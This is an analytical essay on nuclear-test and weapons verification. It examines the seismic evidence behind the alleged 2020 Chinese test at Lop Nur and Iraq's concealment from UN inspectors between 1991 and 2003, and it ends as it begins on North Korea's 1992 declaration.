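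The organisation gave approximate positions for the two events, about 59 kilometres apart. Osugi (2026) notes in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that both positions are more than 100 kilometres from the test site, but they are too rough for this to count much in China's favour. NORSAR found that only the Kazakh station had detected the events, so nobody could locate them exactly. A station with several sensors can estimate a wave's direction from the order in which the wave reaches them, and the distance to its source from the delay between the P-waves and S-waves. At 720 kilometres, an error of 10 degrees in direction moves the estimated source by about 125 kilometres.

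### The accusation and the replies

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation on 6 February at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He alleged that China had muffled its tests because it knew they broke its commitments. In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the treaty.

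On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the event's magnitude at 2.75 and said he saw very little possibility that it was anything but "an explosion, a singular explosion". According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, he declined to say how large the explosion was or whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings. Six days later he told the Geneva conference that the signal fitted neither mining nor an earthquake, and that he believed "more will be coming".

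A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries the previous October. China did not comment on the seismic events (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). The suspicion about American motives has some basis, because Yeaw argued in August that suspected Chinese testing justified preparations to resume American tests (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). China also has a motive to test, since it is expanding its arsenal with data from only 45 acknowledged tests, against more than 1,000 for the United States, but neither country's motive is evidence about what happened on 22 June.

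The treaty organisation changed its tone. On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. On 17 February it disclosed the two events and added that its data alone could not establish their cause with confidence, because the network can identify nuclear tests only if their yield is about 500 tons or more. Osugi finds the change unexplained. Readers could easily have mistaken the earlier statement, but not the later one, for a finding that China had not tested.

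Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, show how easily analysts can give such silence too much weight. They searched several geological databases, found no seismic event at Lop Nur on that day, and quoted the earlier statement as further confirmation, even though Makanchi had already recorded the two events. They also compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but they drew no conclusion from this because a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible.

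### What independent seismologists could tell

The strongest public evidence for an explosion is that NORSAR found strong P-waves compared with S-waves, as expected from an explosion. But Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that the signal was weak, that a single station had recorded it, and that it could still have been a natural event.

Relying on one station is risky because an earthquake sends out its waves unevenly. In directions where the S-waves are weak, a station can record an earthquake that looks like an explosion. Several stations spread around the source would make this mistake much less likely. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

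The 12-second gap also has conflicting interpretations. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, interprets the second signal as the collapse of the cavity after the explosion, and thinks the pair matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts. Stone (2026), in *Can it Be An Earthquake*, writes that closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion and a collapse, or from earthquakes alone. Rombach's interpretation has two further problems. The published positions of the two signals are 59 kilometres apart, so they would have to be badly wrong for both signals to come from the same cavity, though an error that large is possible. Full muffling also leaves the surrounding rock undamaged, so a prompt collapse would suggest that the muffling had worked poorly, unless the cavity was already unstable.

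Past events at Lop Nur are of limited help in choosing between these readings. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared the waves from a magnitude 4.8 earthquake near the site with those from earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests, and found that they looked more like those from the earthquakes. But the ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). Even the smallest shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as a magnitude 2.75 event would. China had no reason to muffle those tests, so they reveal little about what a small muffled one would look like from Kazakhstan.

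### Whether Kitov found the event

Kitov's preprint re-examining the recordings is the closest available work to a technical study of that day. No peer-reviewed analysis of the event seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Kitov knew the date of the alleged test only from the news and did not know its time, so he searched recordings from 21 to 23 June across an area that includes Lop Nur. As templates he used 76 past events from the network's reviewed bulletin, which lists events that human analysts have checked.

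The search produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. For the same area and days, the reviewed bulletin contained only one event, at 10:38 UTC on 22 June. Kitov considered its magnitude, 3.87, too large for it to be mistaken for the alleged test. It also occurred 80 minutes after the alleged test. Most of the candidates were in places already known for seismic or industrial activity, and their times of day suggested to him that most came from open-pit mining and other industry.

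Kitov does not claim that any candidate matches the alleged test, and he plots the candidates on a map without listing their times or positions. Both of the treaty organisation's positions lie inside his search area, so one of the 12 candidates could be the event. He could also have missed it. His method accepts a candidate only if the stations that recorded it have enough combined weight, and a signal that only Makanchi recorded might not have qualified. He also chose his templates from a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart, so the nearest template may have been too far away to match. A list of the candidates' times would show whether any of them occurred at 09:18.

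His figures for the wider region are more informative. The bulletin lists more than 5,000 events there from 2003 to 2025. Small earthquakes normally outnumber large ones by a regular ratio, but below about magnitude 4 the bulletin lists fewer events than that ratio implies, so it misses a growing share of real events as magnitude falls. Ground motion at magnitude 2.75 is about 18 times weaker than at magnitude 4, so an event that small could easily be missing from the bulletin whether it was a nuclear test, a quarry blast or an earthquake.

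### How large an explosion could it have been?

NORSAR estimated that a tamped explosion of 3 to 15 tons would produce a signal like this one. Dando told NPR that the yield was perhaps tens of tons, and Rombach attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department. If China muffled the explosion, the real yield was larger, by a factor nobody outside China can measure. The table multiplies NORSAR's range by several possible factors.

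| Assumed muffling factor | Yield, taking NORSAR's low figure | Yield, taking NORSAR's high figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 tons | 15 tons |
| 10 (cautious planning figure for hard rock) | 30 tons | 150 tons |
| 20–40 (range for rock that Liang cites) | 60–120 tons | 300–600 tons |
| 70 (best recorded, in salt) | 210 tons | 1,050 tons |

The choice of row depends partly on geology. Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as built into a salt lake and therefore well suited to muffling, but Liang points out that China's tests there took place in granite or other rock. Unless someone shows that China dug a cavity in thick salt, it is safer to use the factors for rock.

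Rombach argues that the event was nuclear by multiplying the State Department's 10 tons by factors of 20 to 40. This gives 200 to 400 tons, which he reasons is more powerful than the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments. The argument is circular, because the large yield comes entirely from the assumption that China was hiding a test. Without that assumption, about 10 tons of ordinary explosive packed in rock would account for the signal. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) lists a powerful conventional detonation among the ways the American conclusion could be wrong. Rombach accepts that the evidence is inconclusive, though he thinks governments should take the accusation seriously.

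### Creating the missing cases in Nevada

The United States has begun to produce examples that the seismic record lacks. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site. NNSA (2026) describes the experiment as especially focused on detecting decoupled explosions. Researchers added radioactive tracers and measured the results with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and samplers for gases and tracers. They plan to check their models and refine their detection algorithms with the data.

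The experimenters in such a trial know what they set off and how they muffled it, so they can find out which traces survive the muffling and at what strength a detector begins to miss them. More recordings of earthquakes cannot show this. But the experimenters used chemical explosives in Nevada rock and a muffling method that American engineers chose, and a Chinese team might choose differently. The agency also announced no test of whether analysts could find and identify the blast without being told about it, which would be closer to the verifier's task.

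In its announcement, the agency says the United States "determined" that China conducted a test in June 2020, but it cites only DiNanno's February statement. Nevada data cannot make up for the lack of recordings of the 2020 event from other directions. To judge that event, it would be at least as useful to know how often ordinary small earthquakes near Lop Nur look like explosions in recordings from Makanchi. Seismologists could estimate this from existing recordings of events whose source other stations have established.

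### Why the accusation is hard to prove or refute

The monitoring network's failure to identify a test does not clear China. If a verifier would miss almost any test of this size, an analyst should be about as suspicious after it detects nothing as before. The lack of reported radioactive debris is weak evidence of innocence too, because a state that muffled a test would also try to contain the debris.

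The possibility of muffling does not show that China conducted a nuclear test either. Muffling could explain how a nuclear test produced such a weak signal, but a small earthquake would produce a weak signal without it. The balance of P-waves and S-waves is the evidence that could distinguish the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of small explosions would show the pattern seen at Makanchi, and that 30% of small earthquakes would too. An analyst who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the source was an explosion should raise that to 25%. To reach 90%, she would have to start at 75%. Even then, the 90% would be the chance of any explosion, nuclear or not.

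How American officials came to look at this date also matters. If a spy or an intercepted message pointed to 22 June and analysts then found a signal, the match would be impressive. It would be much less impressive if they searched years of recordings for anything near Lop Nur that resembled an explosion, since on the same invented figures 100 small earthquakes would yield about 30 that fit. Yeaw has not said which it was. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025 mentioned no such Chinese testing, as the defence news site TWZ noted. Secret intelligence may well support the accusation. UNITED24 Media relays a *Washington Post* report that American agencies believe China carried out a series of very small tests, but outsiders cannot judge how good that intelligence is.

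China would struggle to refute the charge even if it were innocent. It could publish recordings from its own seismic stations, some of which are closer to Lop Nur than Makanchi is, but a government suspected of hiding a test would also be suspected of altering the data. It could open one tunnel to visitors, but its accusers could say the test took place in another. Visitors would also find less evidence now than in 2020, because xenon-133, one of the radioactive gases that would indicate a recent test, loses half its radioactivity about every five days.

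Rombach sees the lack of a convincing Chinese rebuttal as a reason to take the accusation more seriously. He also reports that China declined the Biden administration's invitation to observe activities at the Nevada site. China's secrecy deserves criticism, but it is weak evidence of a test, because a nuclear power also has lawful weapons work to hide. American officials had previously treated Iraq's failure to disprove that it had hidden weapons as a sign of guilt.

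The treaty provides ways to investigate such a dispute, including formal requests for clarification and on-site inspections near the suspected source. None of them can be used until nine more countries, including China and the United States, ratify the treaty. If inspections had been available in 2020, inspectors could have looked for physical evidence while it was fresh.

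## Iraq and its inspectors, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had powers that nobody has at Lop Nur. They could enter any site without notice, copy documents, take samples and photograph the country from the air. Even so, Iraq denied that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme, and the inspectors could not prove otherwise until 1995. By 2003 Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons left, but the United States and governments in Europe and the Middle East suspected that it did.

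### Safeguards before the war

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. In practice the agency checked only the material and sites that a state declared. Most of what Iraq declared was at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad, where inspectors verified the uranium fuel for the research reactors and found no diversion. The highly enriched uranium in that fuel was still in Iraq after the war, so this finding seems to have been correct. But the inspectors did not know that Iraq was also developing machines to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

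Israel bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981. Four months later, according to *Deception Activities*, a compilation from the Federation of American Scientists, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar reportedly persuaded Saddam Hussein that Iraq could stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and start a secret weapons programme without serious difficulty. The programme eventually employed more than 20,000 people. It made the most progress with electromagnetic separation, which uses a magnet to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter isotope, which a bomb needs, follows a tighter curve than the heavier one. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based on Iraqi government records that coalition forces captured in 2003, dates Iraq's first successful separation to January 1986.

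Iraq knew how the agency worked, partly because an Iraqi physicist had served as one of its inspectors. According to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist who defected, said that officials rehearsed their answers for days and led inspectors along fixed paths that avoided the secret buildings. The article warrants some caution because it also repeats a claim that Iraq was hiding three or four atomic bombs in 1998, and nobody ever found any. But Hamza's account is consistent with the fact that the agency learned of many buildings at Tuwaitha only from aerial photographs taken after the war.

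Iraq also planned to exploit the timing of inspections. After the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, ordered a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb within six months. In November 1990, the IAEA checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel, which contained about 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to the Middle East Policy Council article, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had intended to divert all of it after that visit, enrich part of it further and have a weapon's metal parts ready by April 1991. The next inspection might have correctly found the fuel missing, but possibly too late to prevent Iraq from building a bomb. The coalition's air attacks, which began on 17 January 1991, ended the effort, so it is not known whether the plan would have worked.

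Away from Tuwaitha, Iraq mainly tried to deceive satellite photo analysts. The United States had shared satellite photographs with Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, so Iraqi officials knew roughly what the satellites could see. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence and no visible power supply. Tucker (1996), a former UN inspector in Iraq, explains in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that the plant got its electricity through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away, and that it needed no fence of its own because it stood inside a large military zone. He adds that Iraq bought magnets 4.5 metres across from a European foundry as rough castings and finished them in Iraq so that the order would not arouse suspicion.

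Tucker also thinks Iraq chose electromagnetic separation because few American photo analysts would recognise it. *Sanctions with Inspectors* suggests a simpler reason. After the Israeli raid, Saddam told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies, which ruled out plutonium and large-scale enrichment with centrifuges. That instruction could have led to the same choice even if no Iraqi knew what American analysts had studied.

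Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the IAEA, compared the agency of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Its record of verifying declared fuel did not show whether Iraq was enriching uranium elsewhere. The agency's failure in Iraq led its members to agree on an additional protocol, now in force in many countries, which gives inspectors wider access.

### What Iraq declared in April 1991

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. Economic sanctions would stay in place until it complied. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, points out that the burden of proof lay with Iraq. Iraq had to declare everything, and the inspectors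 had to verify what it declared.

Iraqi scientists advised making a full declaration because they doubted that anyone could hide programmes with thousands of employees from inspectors who could go anywhere. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer recounts in *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), a lecture based on Iraqi and UN papers, that Kamel overruled them and decided that Iraq should declare only what the outside world already knew. He told Jafar, who was preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already."

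This approach exploited the fact that inspectors check a declaration by comparing it with what they know from other sources. If a state declares exactly what it thinks they know, the two will usually match, however much the state has left out. Tucker noticed that Iraq's declarations grew to resemble Western intelligence assessments. Such agreement would be reassuring from an honest state, but here it mainly showed that Iraq had correctly guessed what the inspectors knew.

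The table gives UNSCOM chairman Richard Butler's (1998) figures for what Iraq declared and what it kept back, from *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*. Special warheads are those built to carry chemical or biological agents.

| Weapon | Declared | Kept back | Share kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 | 64% |
| Conventional warheads | 18 | 83 | 82% |
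| Special warheads | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| Chemical weapons, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 | 55% |
| Biological weapons | 0 | all | 100% |

Iraq had used chemical weapons and missiles against Iran, so it could not plausibly deny having them, and it declared nearly half of its chemical weapons. Outsiders knew much less about its biological weapons, and it declared none. In its first nuclear declaration, Iraq said it had no banned nuclear material. Eight days later it admitted only to the material the IAEA had known about before the war and to a peaceful research programme.

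### The photographs and the secret destruction

Before the first IAEA team arrived, Iraqi workers razed the building at Tuwaitha where they had tested their enrichment machines, then covered the site with soil. Elsewhere they buried equipment or drove it around the country on trucks. They poured concrete over revealing features and painted floors to defeat sampling, the method that exposed a false North Korean declaration a year later. Iraqi intelligence officers complained in memos that they could not keep up the pretence for long.

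American analysts had seen large saucer-shaped objects in photographs of Iraq and could not explain them. In June 1991 a human source gave the second IAEA team information that helped identify the objects as magnets from enrichment machines. The inspectors then glimpsed the machines on trucks at a barracks in Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, but Iraqi guards kept the inspectors out until the trucks had gone. American satellites helped UNSCOM trace the trucks to a military transport depot at Fallujah. On 28 June the inspectors reached the depot as the trucks were leaving and photographed the equipment while soldiers fired warning shots over their heads.

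The Security Council sent a delegation to Baghdad. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, offered the Iraqis an excuse by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution, but they insisted that they had no nuclear weapons programme. Meanwhile, on 30 June, Iraq formed a committee under the senior minister Tariq Aziz to decide what to do about the material it had kept. On 7 July it declared its enrichment work, ending a nuclear denial it had kept up for less than three months.

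UNSCOM understood that the same committee decided to destroy many of the hidden weapons without telling the inspectors. In July 1991 Iraqi units blew up missiles and warheads and buried the remains in the desert. They melted down other items, and Iraq later claimed to have thrown some components into rivers and canals. The units kept no written or photographic records. Iraq told the Security Council in 1997 that this was because nobody had foreseen having to prove the destruction. A 2004 CIA assessment quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors* concluded that Iraq was trying to make its false declarations technically true by destroying the evidence against them.

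Iraq admitted the destruction only in March 1992, after UNSCOM had indicated that it had evidence of hidden weapons, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of a British public inquiry into the Iraq war. UNSCOM then tried to draw up a material balance, which meant subtracting what Iraq had used and destroyed from everything it had made or imported to work out what remained. But without records, nobody could check how much Iraq had destroyed, so nobody could be sure how much remained.

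Iraq claimed to have destroyed an estimated 100 tonnes of missile-engine components at Al Alam, near Tikrit, but UNSCOM could account for only 12 tonnes. Iraq then said it had dug up some of the components and melted them. Five such melting operations should have produced about 200 tonnes of ingots. UNSCOM looked for the ingots and could verify only 50 tonnes. Iraq next said that some of the material had gone into rivers and canals, but UNSCOM could not confirm this.

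Iraq also tampered with the evidence. In 1992 it scattered pieces of conventional warheads at places where it claimed to have destroyed 45 special ones. In August 1997 inspectors found pieces of special warheads at a site that Iraq had not declared. Iraqi officials said that a farmer had dug the pieces up, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later they admitted that it was another destruction site and declared that they had destroyed 10 chemical warheads there, but UNSCOM's findings pointed to 15, most of them probably biological. Iraq had lied repeatedly about a site where it had in fact destroyed weapons. Inspectors could reasonably stop believing anything Iraq declared, but its lies did not show that the warheads still existed.

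### How UNSCOM learned what Iraq was hiding

UNSCOM made its most important discovery about biological weapons through foreign companies' sales records, which showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for 22 tons. Iraqi officials claimed that the other 17 had gone to four regional clinics for medical tests, and that rioters had burned down all four after the war. But Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them about 85 years. Hospitals also buy growth media in packages of up to a kilogram, because it spoils soon after opening, while Iraq had bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

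Inspectors found other discrepancies by studying Iraq's declarations. Iraq had named only 10 scientists in its supposedly defensive biological programme, with nobody between the senior officials and the technicians. UNSCOM inferred that Iraq was concealing the middle managers, and eventually determined that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked in the programme. At Al Hakam, a desert plant that Iraq claimed made pesticide and animal feed, a drying machine could produce particles too fine to settle on crops and small enough to inhale deep into the lungs.

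Experience also misled the inspectors at Al Hakam. Many concluded that the plant could not have made biological weapons because it lacked the equipment that protects workers from infection. Iraq later admitted producing thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there. The inspectors had judged the plant by Western safety standards, which Iraq had been willing to ignore. Tucker describes this as a prejudice that Iraqi counterintelligence tried to exploit. But it is not clear that Iraq left out the protective equipment to mislead anyone, since it also let soldiers handle chemical munitions without masks. The inspectors' assumption may have helped Iraq hide the programme even if Iraq had not planned to use it.

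On 1 July 1995, faced with UNSCOM's evidence, Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological programme, although it still denied having made weapons. UNSCOM had forced this admission five weeks before Kamel defected to Jordan on 8 August, the event often credited with exposing the programme. His defection exposed how much else Iraq had kept back. As recently as June, UNSCOM had been in a position to consider closing its main missile and chemical weapons investigations and moving to routine monitoring.

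Under the rule Kamel had imposed in 1991, Iraq declared what it thought the inspectors knew. His defection was so damaging because Iraq could no longer tell what they knew. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds that Saddam disclosed the programmes he feared Kamel had revealed. On 20 August Iraqi officials took UNSCOM's chairman to a chicken farm that they claimed belonged to Kamel, where his team found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents. From these and from new Iraqi declarations, the inspectors learned that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons, had made more chemical weapons than it had declared, and had tried to build a nuclear bomb quickly in 1990.

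Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for hiding it all. UNSCOM's aerial photographs showed nothing stored at the farm before he fled, and considerable activity the day after, including the delivery of containers. Defectors also reported that the documents had been scattered around Baghdad. UNSCOM therefore suspected that the security services had gathered the papers after Kamel left, sorted them, and handed over only some.

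UNSCOM began to investigate the people who did the hiding, because whoever had moved and guarded the documents for four years might still be guarding weapons. In a June 1998 briefing, available as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), UNSCOM traced the work to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, two of the forces that protected Saddam. An officer of the Guard had hidden missile-production equipment at his private villa from July 1991 until March 1992. Iraq claimed to have sent ten truckloads of such equipment to Al Alam in July 1991, but UNSCOM discovered that more than 100 vehicles had been there. It also found that Special Security convoys could pass through checkpoints without papers.

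The evidence for the villa was strong, because UNSCOM had information from other sources and later confirmed it. The evidence about the vehicles was much weaker. UNSCOM never learned what most of them carried, and it called the evidence from its later inspections circumstantial.

Iraq spied on the inspectors. Its agents bugged their hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and listened to their radios. When UNSCOM's chairman met Kamel in Jordan, Kamel recognised the chairman's interpreter as a spy he had planted himself. Tucker names this surveillance as one reason surprise inspections often found nothing after 1992. Inspectors found some sites swept clean, as if the Iraqis had expected them. But Iraq had already destroyed most of its weapons, so at other sites it must have had nothing to remove. An inspector who found an empty building in 1994 could not easily tell whether Iraq had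 cleared it before the inspection or had nothing there to remove.

### Hiding weapons and protecting Saddam

From 1996 UNSCOM tried to search the offices and bases of the organisations it suspected of concealment. That June, Iraq refused to admit inspectors to five military bases in and around Baghdad, saying the searches threatened national security. UNSCOM had good reason to look there. But Saddam also depended on the forces stationed there to prevent a coup or an assassination, so he had reason to keep foreigners out whether or not the buildings contained anything related to weapons.

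Saddam Hussein's fear of spying was reasonable. UNSCOM relied on intelligence from foreign governments, including Israel's. In December 1998 the inspectors left Iraq only hours before American and British aircraft began three days of bombing. By early 1999 news reports alleged that the United States had used the inspections to gather intelligence for its own purposes. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, acknowledges a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American influence.

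Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had given up most of its weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that this was mainly because Saddam feared that admitting more would bring further punishment, and expected no reward for it. The American position gave him little reason to expect one, because in 1997 the US secretary of state implied that sanctions would stay while he was in power. The paper accepts that the need to protect the regime also mattered later in the 1990s, especially from 1998. Another explanation, popular after the invasion, is that Saddam was bluffing because he wanted Iran, Israel and his domestic enemies to think he still had the weapons. The paper finds no new support for this in the captured records.

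Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that a new admission would prove Iraq had lied before and make sanctions relief less likely, but continued denial would also keep the sanctions in place. Even when the leadership chose to cooperate, subordinates did not always obey. In her lecture, she describes ministers in 2002 and 2003 pleading with officials for hours to believe that an order to help the inspectors was genuine. Some people hid centrifuge designs and other valuable documents, sometimes for profit. Foreign analysts who saw such an incident would naturally have taken it for government policy.

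These explanations are compatible, and the importance of each probably changed over time. But the evidence shows that Iraq was hiding real violations after 1991. In 1993 and 1994 it secretly worked on banned missiles and tried to copy the gyroscopes that guide them, using staff and factories that UNSCOM was monitoring. In November 1995, three months after Kamel's defection, inspectors also uncovered a covert effort to import guidance equipment. UNMOVIC reports that the missile projects stopped once monitoring was fully working, and that Iraq returned to banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no UN inspectors were in the country. Monitoring therefore seems to have deterred violations that careful accounting of past activity could not have prevented.

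### Disbelieving inspectors who found nothing

By the end of the 1990s, inspectors had a fairly accurate picture of what remained of Iraq's weapons programmes. In February 1999 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq still had meaningful amounts of material for a nuclear weapon or the means to produce it, but said it could not be absolutely certain. The next month, a UN panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". The Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, records both findings and the panel's warning that important questions remained.

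Others took unanswered questions as evidence of weapons. One example is a report by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, on the resignation of the UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter in 1998. Inspectors had found an Iraqi Air Force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped fewer chemical bombs on Iran than it claimed. The report inferred that several thousand bombs and 700 tons of chemical agent "may well still be in Iraq's possession". But these figures were differences between two sets of records, and the missing bombs could have been among the weapons Iraq had destroyed without documentation.

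The same report relayed intelligence that Iraq was hiding all the parts for three nuclear weapons except the nuclear material. It warned that Iraq changed its hiding methods every 30 days, so a delayed inspection might find nothing and allow Iraq to claim that nothing had been there. The tactic was real and the warning was sensible, but anyone who used it to explain every empty building could never learn from an inspection that the weapons were gone. Ritter seems to have changed his emphasis. Less than two years later, *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter, 2000) argued that Iraq had in an important sense been disarmed.

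UN inspectors returned in late November 2002 and worked until mid-March 2003, a few days before the American-led invasion. They found no stockpiles. Helfont (2023) notes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that the invading forces found none either. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them. American troops recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions in the following years, but these were left over from the 1980s.

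The mistaken judgement dated back to October 1991, when the CIA, with the truck chase fresh in mind, concluded that Iraq's defiance almost certainly came more from a wish to keep its future options open than from fear of revealing past wrongdoing. Braut-Hegghammer considers this sensible at the time but finds that nobody seriously revisited it. According to a 2010 article in The Foreign Service Journal, American analysts similarly came to assume that Iraq always deceived inspectors and did so because it had weapons to hide.

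Obstruction is strong evidence of hidden weapons only if a state without them would probably cooperate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst thinks Iraq is as likely to have hidden weapons as not, and that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If she thinks a disarmed Iraq would obstruct them only 10% of the time, then seeing obstruction should raise her estimate of the chance that Iraq has hidden weapons from 50% to 90%. If she thinks a disarmed Iraq would obstruct them 80% of the time, to protect its leader or conceal old lies, her estimate should rise only to 53%.

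Now suppose that the inspectors return and find nothing. An analyst who starts out 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and assumes that inspectors would miss them 90% of the time, should still be 89% sure. One who starts at 53% and assumes a miss rate of 20% should drop to about 18%. Both have seen the same obstruction and the same empty buildings, but they make different assumptions about how a disarmed Iraq would behave and how often inspectors miss hidden weapons. Iraq's record of deceit is not enough to show which assumptions are right.

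Both sides of the debate judged the inspectors by their past performance. Before inspections resumed, another Washington Institute article pointed out that the IAEA had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1990, and warned that imperfect inspections would create a false sense of security. An Arms Control Association article cited the inspectors' past success to argue that they could reach high confidence in Iraq's disarmament if they were allowed back. The record of success was more relevant, because the IAEA had missed the programme by looking only at what Iraq declared, while the inspectors of 2002 could go anywhere. A verifier's past misses are poor evidence about its future ones when its powers and sources of information have changed this much. But even the Arms Control Association article said that Saddam was probably rebuilding some of his programmes.

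The suspicion had some basis, because UNSCOM also had the right to go anywhere and Iraq still hid its biological weapons from it until 1995. But Iraq could no longer meet the demand to prove that it had no weapons left, because it had destroyed them without keeping the proof. UNMOVIC later said that "trying to prove the negative" was in many cases impossible. South Africa did not have this problem when it admitted its past nuclear weapons programme and invited inspectors to verify that it was over.

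Better evidence might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who think the American government mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, officials had reasons to invade that no inspection report could have removed. The misjudgement about weapons may have done more to justify the war than to cause it.

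### How much Iraq designed around the inspectors

Iraq's deceptions had different targets, and they do not all provide the same kind of evidence about verifiers.

| What Iraq did | Main target of the deception | Did inspectors have access? | What helped to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium in secret before 1991 | Satellite analysts and foreign suppliers | Not in practice | A human source, satellites and inspectors' photographs |
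| Planned to divert reactor fuel | IAEA inspectors | Yes, at their next visit | Disclosures after Kamel's defection |
| Denied its biological weapons | UNSCOM | Yes | Suppliers' records |
| Destroyed weapons in secret | UNSCOM and the IAEA | Yes | Other evidence that Iraq had kept weapons |

The enrichment programme is the most famous failure of inspection in Iraq, but it is weak evidence that an evader can defeat an accurate verifier by studying how it works. IAEA inspectors missed the programme because they never went to Tarmiya, and even a perfectly accurate inspector at Tuwaitha would have missed it. Iraq needed to know only that the agency checked declared sites, which was public knowledge. A verifier's accuracy record applies only to the places it examines, and a state can put its violation somewhere else.

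The deceptions of 1991 to 1995 are much better evidence. Iraq matched its declarations to what the inspectors already knew, coached witnesses and planted false fragments. The inspectors had full legal access, yet parts of the deception lasted four years. UNSCOM's early success in finding missiles and chemical weapons gave little indication of how much Iraq was still hiding, and in June 1995 UNSCOM was ready to close both files.

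Iraq's methods were often clumsy, though, and the inspectors had evidence that Iraq could not control. It could not alter a foreign company's sales records or know what a defector had told his interviewers. Few verifiers will have such advantages. Iraq had accepted inspections after losing a war, under threat of more force, and several governments gave the inspectors intelligence they would not normally share.

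Analysts also rarely learn the truth so fully. An occupying army captured Iraq's files, and a large team searched the country for the weapons. Without those files and that search, analysts would probably still be arguing about what happened to the missing tonnes from Al Alam.

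## North Korea's 1992 declaration and the laboratory analysis that contradicted it

An evader can also misjudge a verifier. In May 1992, a year after the IAEA began to learn how much it had missed in Iraq, North Korea told the agency that the new North Korean plant had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once. Within about two months, samples from inside the plant gave inspectors reason to doubt the claim. But inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium North Korea had left out of its declaration.

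### What North Korea declared

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. On 4 May it submitted its initial report, a list of nuclear material and facilities for inspectors to check. The list included a small reactor at Yongbyon and a nearby "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was an unfinished reprocessing plant for chemically separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

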